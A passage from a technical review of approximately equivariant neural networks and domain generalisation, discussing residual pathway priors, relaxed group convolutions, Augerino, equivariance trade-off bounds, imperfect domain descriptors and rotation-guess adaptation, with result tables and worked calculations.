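| Approximate | Pendulum with wind | Better than both the strict and the ordinary network |
| Wrong | Stretching treated as a symmetry of inertia | About as good as the ordinary network; the strict one fails |

The last row shows an error in the family of maps. Finzi and colleagues replaced rotations and reflections with the group of all linear maps that preserve volume and orientation, which includes maps that stretch in one direction and squeeze in another.

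Their other results are less uniform. They added a free path to a convolutional network, which is equivariant to shifts, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on numerical datasets rearranged into images, where a shift has no meaning. The table gives the percentage error on CIFAR-10 and the mean squared error on two of the numerical datasets.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Energy | Wine |
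|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 37.6 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Residual pathway | 12.6 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Convolutional | 12.0 | 1.34 | 0.79 |

On Energy, the wrong symmetry still seems to have done some of its harm to the residual pathway network, though the results vary too much between runs to be sure. The network was clearly worse than an ordinary one at predicting the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, with a relative error of 20.0% against 16.0% after 100 steps. These results only partly support Finzi and colleagues' description of the method as "a safe choice" when the nature of the data is uncertain.

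### Setting the strength of the prior

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes a similar model as a tunable trade-off. The model adds the output of an unconstrained network to that of an exactly equivariant one, and its training loss includes $\beta$ times the mean squared output of the unconstrained network. A large $\beta$ makes the model almost strictly equivariant, while $\beta = 0$ removes the penalty.

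A simple calculation shows why the setting matters. Suppose the true answer departs from the symmetry by $b$, and an unpenalised free network would estimate this departure with noise of variance $v$. The penalty divides the estimate by $1 + \beta$, so the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\beta^2 b^2 + v}{(1+\beta)^2}$$

The error is smallest at $\beta = v/b^2$. With $b = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the strict model has an error of 0.25, the free model has an error of 1, and the best compromise, at $\beta = 4$, has an error of 0.20. But choosing $\beta = 0.1$ would give an error of 0.83, much worse than the strict model's. The best setting depends on the size of the departure, which the designer usually doesn't know.

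In domain generalisation, the data may depart from the assumed transformation differently in the hidden domain than in the training domains. A part of the model that the transformation does not constrain, fitted to digits rotated by 0° to 60°, can produce arbitrary outputs at 75°, even with a penalty on its outputs at the training angles.

The training domains may not show that a symmetry is inexact. The 2026 study breaks a three-dimensional rotational symmetry by singling out the vertical axis. Rotations about that axis still preserve the broken system, so a strictly equivariant model trained only on those rotations would fit it perfectly. The study therefore trains on rotations of up to 90° about randomly chosen axes.

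The study also reports that data augmentation can help an unconstrained network match an equivariant one's task performance, but does not make it exactly equivariant. When training covers only some of the rotations, scaling up closes neither the performance gap nor the equivariance gap.

### Filters that can vary with orientation

*Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (Wang, Walters and Yu, 2022) relaxes the equivariance constraint on the network's filters. Its motivating example is heat spreading through a metal plate. The heat equation has full rotational symmetry, but slight variations in the plate's thickness break that symmetry.

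In a group-equivariant layer, the weight connecting an input orientation $h$ to an output orientation $g$ depends only on the turn between them, $g^{-1}h$. The relaxed layer combines $K$ such sets of weights in proportions that can vary with $h$:

$$\Psi(g, h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(h)\,\Psi_k(g^{-1}h)$$

If the proportions $w_k(h)$ are the same for every orientation $h$, the layer is exactly equivariant. If they differ, the layer can give a corner at 0° more weight than the same corner at 90°. Training penalises differences between the proportions at different orientations. Increasing the number of sets of weights, $K$, allows larger departures from symmetry, and $K = 3$ usually gave the best predictions in the experiments.

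They prove that a strictly equivariant model $f_\theta$ cannot fit an approximately symmetric function $f$ perfectly. Write $g$ for a transformation of either the input or the output, and suppose that it preserves lengths. Then

$$\|f(gx) - g f(x)\| \le \|f(gx) - f_\theta(gx)\| + \|f_\theta(x) - f(x)\|$$

The left side is the true function's departure from symmetry, and the right side is the sum of the model's errors at $gx$ and at $x$. At least one of those errors must therefore be at least half the departure. If the true cooling rate is 1.0 in one orientation and 1.2 in the other, an invariant model must be wrong by at least 0.1 in one of the two orientations.

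When the data depart only slightly from the assumed symmetry, the mismatch does little harm, and a strictly equivariant model may still do better than an unconstrained one if training data are scarce. However, Wang, Walters and Yu report that their relaxed equivariant networks beat both strictly equivariant networks and networks with no built-in symmetry on simulated smoke and real jet flow.

Relaxed filters rely on the departure from exact symmetry being the same in the hidden domain as in the training domains. A network that learns the effect of a steady north wind from the training domains will apply the same correction in a hidden domain where the wind blows from the east. A strictly equivariant network would not correct for the wind in any domain, which might lead to a smaller error in the hidden one.

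### Learning the range of a transformation

If the designer knows the family of transformations but not its range, training can estimate the range. Benton and colleagues proposed such a method, Augerino, in 2020. For rotations, Augerino draws a random number $u$ between −1 and 1 and turns the image by $a u$ degrees, so $a$ sets the largest possible turn. Because the angle is a smooth function of $a$, training can adjust $a$ along with the network's weights. At test time, Augerino averages the network's predictions over several random turns.

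Widening the range does little to help the model fit the training labels, so training also has to reward a larger $a$. The range then grows until larger rotations start to cause errors, for example by making 6s look like 9s. This could help with a hidden angle of 75°, because turning a 60° digit by another 15° doesn't conflict with any training label. But the learned range shows which rotations are compatible with the labels, not which angles will occur in use. Finzi and colleagues note that the method also cannot build equivariance into the architecture.

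### How much symmetry to impose

Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, distinguish two ways of relaxing a symmetry. Under *approximate equivariance*, no transformation in the group changes a model's loss by more than $\varepsilon$. Under *partial equivariance*, this limit applies to only a fraction $\lambda$ of the group.

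When $\varepsilon > 0$, the transformations that satisfy the limit need not form a group, so a model can satisfy it for small turns but not for the half turn. They always form a group when $\varepsilon = 0$, which is why exact invariance to small turns extends to half turns.

Their main theorem bounds the sum of two errors. One is the *approximation error*, the loss of the best model that satisfies the symmetry. The other is the *generalisation error*, the amount by which a model's true loss can exceed its training loss. For a finite group with $\varepsilon = 0$ and enough examples $n$, the part of the bound that depends on $\lambda$ is

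$$C^2 \lambda^{2/d_G} + \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{n\lambda}}$$

where $d_G$ is the dimension of the group, roughly 1 for evenly spaced rotations in the plane. Imposing more symmetry raises the first term, because fewer models are available, and lowers the second, because each example tells the learner about more inputs.

Treating $\lambda$ as continuous and setting $d_G = 1$, the bound is lowest at

$$\lambda^* = \left(\frac{C_1}{4C^2\sqrt{n}}\right)^{2/5}$$

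Petrache and Trivedi illustrate their theorem with $C = C_1 = 0.04$, for which the best share of the group to impose is 52% with 1,000 examples and 13% with a million. A learner with more data needs the symmetry less, so the error from imposing it matters more.

They conclude that a model does best when its symmetry matches that of the data. Their final bound supports this only weakly, because $C$ depends on how quickly the correct answer changes with the input, not on whether the answer is symmetric. Following the formula can therefore mean imposing only part of a symmetry even when the task has all of it. An intermediate result, Proposition 5.1, measures the mismatch more directly and gives zero approximation error for an exactly symmetric task.

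The theorem also assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so following it may result in too little symmetry for a hidden domain. Training on a million digits rotated by 0° to 60° greatly reduces the need for invariance at those angles, but it gives the network no examples at 75°.

### Noisy, redundant and missing descriptors

Cai and colleagues tested what happens when a domain's descriptor, the set of numbers that describes it, is imperfect. They added two safeguards to their method of moving a classifier's weights between domains. A *gate* multiplies each number in the descriptor by a learned factor, which can suppress numbers that have no effect. A *local chart* restricts the method to moving weights between domains with similar descriptors, so a single rule does not have to work across the whole range.

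They used the two crescent-shaped classes that rotate and change size, and damaged the descriptors in three ways:

- They added up to five random numbers to each descriptor. Without the gate, the error rose above 30%, close to ERM's 34.7%. With the gate, it rose much less.
- They replaced the scale and angle with a longer list of random linear combinations of the two. The error stayed below 10% with or without the gate.
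- They started with eight such combinations and removed between one and seven of them. Without local charts the method failed as more disappeared, while with them its accuracy declined gradually.

The last test probably removes less information than it seems to. Two different linear combinations of scale and angle are generally enough to recover both, so only removing the seventh number necessarily loses information. The earlier failures may show that the method has trouble using awkwardly coded descriptors, rather than that it lacks information about a cause of variation.

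Cai and colleagues also used real datasets, where the quality of the descriptors varies. The first task is to predict gender from American school portraits, using the year as the descriptor. The second is to classify papers by title, using information about the publisher as the descriptor. The third is to identify land use in satellite images, using a country's climate statistics as the descriptor. The table gives percentage error on unseen domains.

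| Task | Descriptor | ERM | Weights computed from the descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits | Year | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| Paper titles | Publisher information | 35.6 | 34.7 |
| Satellite images | Climate statistics | 37.1 | 35.9 |

Using the year, which places each portrait collection exactly in time, nearly halves the error. Using climate, which is only one of many differences between countries, improves the result by about one percentage point. The tasks also differ in other ways, so descriptor quality may not fully explain the gap. On the satellite images, removing the gate raised the error to 42.8%, well above ERM. Imperfect knowledge can therefore be worse than none if the method relies on all of it equally.

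### Starting from a guessed rotation

In domain adaptation, a few examples from the new domain can correct a poor guess. Scheel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Domain Adaptation with Loosely Coupled Samples*, trained a network on upright MNIST digits and adapted it to digits turned by 180°. They placed a small network, the converter, in front of the classifier. For each image, it outputs a rotation and a shift that should make the image look like the original training data. Adaptation has three steps:

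1. Train the converter to output the designer's guess.
2. Refine it by comparing each converted image with five upright images of the same digit.
3. Retrain the classifier's last layer on labelled images from the new domain.

The guess was either no rotation or exactly 180°. The table gives percentage accuracy on the turned digits.

| Examples from the new domain | Retraining the last layer only | Converter, no rotation assumed | Converter, 180° assumed |
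|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 91.2 |
| 1,000 | 90.8 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| 2,000 | 97.2 | 96.6 | 96.9 |

Without any adaptation, accuracy was 15.3%. Knowing the rotation was worth almost 15 percentage points with 100 examples and almost nothing with 2,000.

The refinement in step 2 helped little on these digits, and Scheel and colleagues note that aligning images by comparing pixels is difficult. This may be because the strokes are only two pixels wide. When the guess is wrong by 180°, a slightly better angle usually brings no more of the strokes into overlap, so the pixel distance barely helps the converter choose which way to turn. Strokes 10 pixels from the centre start to overlap only when the error is below about 11°. Refinement might therefore work much better from a guess of 170° or 175°, but the experiment did not test this.

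Scheel and colleagues also used a deliberately crude guess on real traffic data. They took a system that predicts lane changes on German roads and adapted it to American ones, where drivers weave more within their lanes. Their guess placed every car that was not changing lanes exactly in the middle of its lane, which is false but removes the weaving. With 100 examples, a converter that started from this guess gave 3.4 false alarms per real event, compared with 4.6 for one that started from no change, but the system recognised lane changes about 0.16 seconds later.

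None of these experiments gives a method increasingly wrong angles for an unseen domain, such as 70°, 60° and 45° for a domain at 75°, and then measures accuracy on that domain. Cai and colleagues add or remove numbers but never misstate the angle, and the guesses of Scheel and colleagues are wrong by either 0° or 180°. Tang's motion-sensor experiment, where a mirror along the wrong axis lowered accuracy, comes closer, but it tests only one wrong map. Rotated MNIST would suit a test with increasing errors, since its true angles are known and can be misstated by any amount.
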